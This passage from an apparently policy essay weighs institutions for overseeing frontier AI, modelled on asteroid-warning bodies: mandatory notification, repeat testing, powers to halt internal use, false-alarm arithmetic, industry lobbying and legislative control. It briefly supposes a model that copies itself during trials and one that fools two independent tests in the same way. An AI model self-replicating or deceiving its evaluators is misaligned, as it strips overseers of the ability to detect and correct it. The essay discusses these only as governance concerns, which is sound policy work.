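Today the developer might stop work, call in outside testers and tell the government at once, or it might keep using the model and include the result in its next summary for California. In a complete system, it would have to notify the American testing center within two days and keep the model in a sealed environment while another team repeated the test. If the second team confirmed the result, a named official would have to order safeguards or explain publicly why they were unnecessary. The developer could resume normal use once outside testers confirmed that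 the safeguards worked.

Notification and repeat testing would be the easier half of this system to build, because governments wouldn't have to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. The power to stop internal use would be much harder to establish, because it would cost companies money and lawmakers would have to define when it applies. It would also apply only within a country's own borders. Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. The UN's asteroid groups suggest that countries will accept an advisory body long before one that can give them orders.

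### Could these institutions do harm?

A threshold can make a rough estimate look exact. In the example, a model that copies itself in 4.9 percent of trials is hardly safer than one that does so in 5.1 percent, but only the second would trigger action. The asteroid formula also gives very different scores for 2024 YR4 depending on which background rate is used. These problems are a stronger argument against using one number to stop a project than against using it to order a second test. Officials could publish the likely range with every result and require several kinds of evidence before taking a major step such as stopping a project.

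False alarms could also make people stop listening. Suppose testers examine 50 models a year, one of which is dangerous. If their test catches a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 5 percent of the time, they can expect 0.9 correct alarms and 2.45 false ones, so only 27 percent of alarms would be correct. Requiring a second, independent test to agree would raise that to 87 percent, but it would also raise the chance of missing the dangerous model from 10 to 19 percent. The second test would help less if a model could fool both tests in the same way. Testers could handle most false alarms privately, as astronomers do with routine checks, and publish the record later.

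Industry influence is harder to address because companies have most of the technical knowledge and wrote many of the proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic governance of frontier AI a markup* describes how OpenAI offered a full federal framework in June 2026, when Washington was still looking for one. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI praised OpenAI's ideas on auditing and incident reporting but pointed to its executives' role in a political committee that lobbies for industry-friendly policies. Brockman, who cowrote the November proposal, has been a major donor.

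A company can sincerely want safety rules and still prefer ones that hurt its competitors more. A perplexity limit, for example, would favor companies that are better at reinforcement learning. Governments will need the companies' data and expertise, but they don't have to let companies choose the threshold or pay the auditors directly. The White House accord leaves auditing mostly to its signatories, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) list in *AISN #83* as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

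Automatic rules can also take decisions away from elected politicians. Altman and Brockman say society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but a threshold written by engineers would settle part of that question without a vote. The asteroid rule raises few such worries because it only requires officials to share information and consider a mission, whereas an order to stop an AI project would affect jobs, research and national security. Legislators could set the trigger themselves, let officials act on it for a limited time, and require a vote to extend the order. They would then debate the trigger before an emergency, when they have more time and know less about which company it will hurt.
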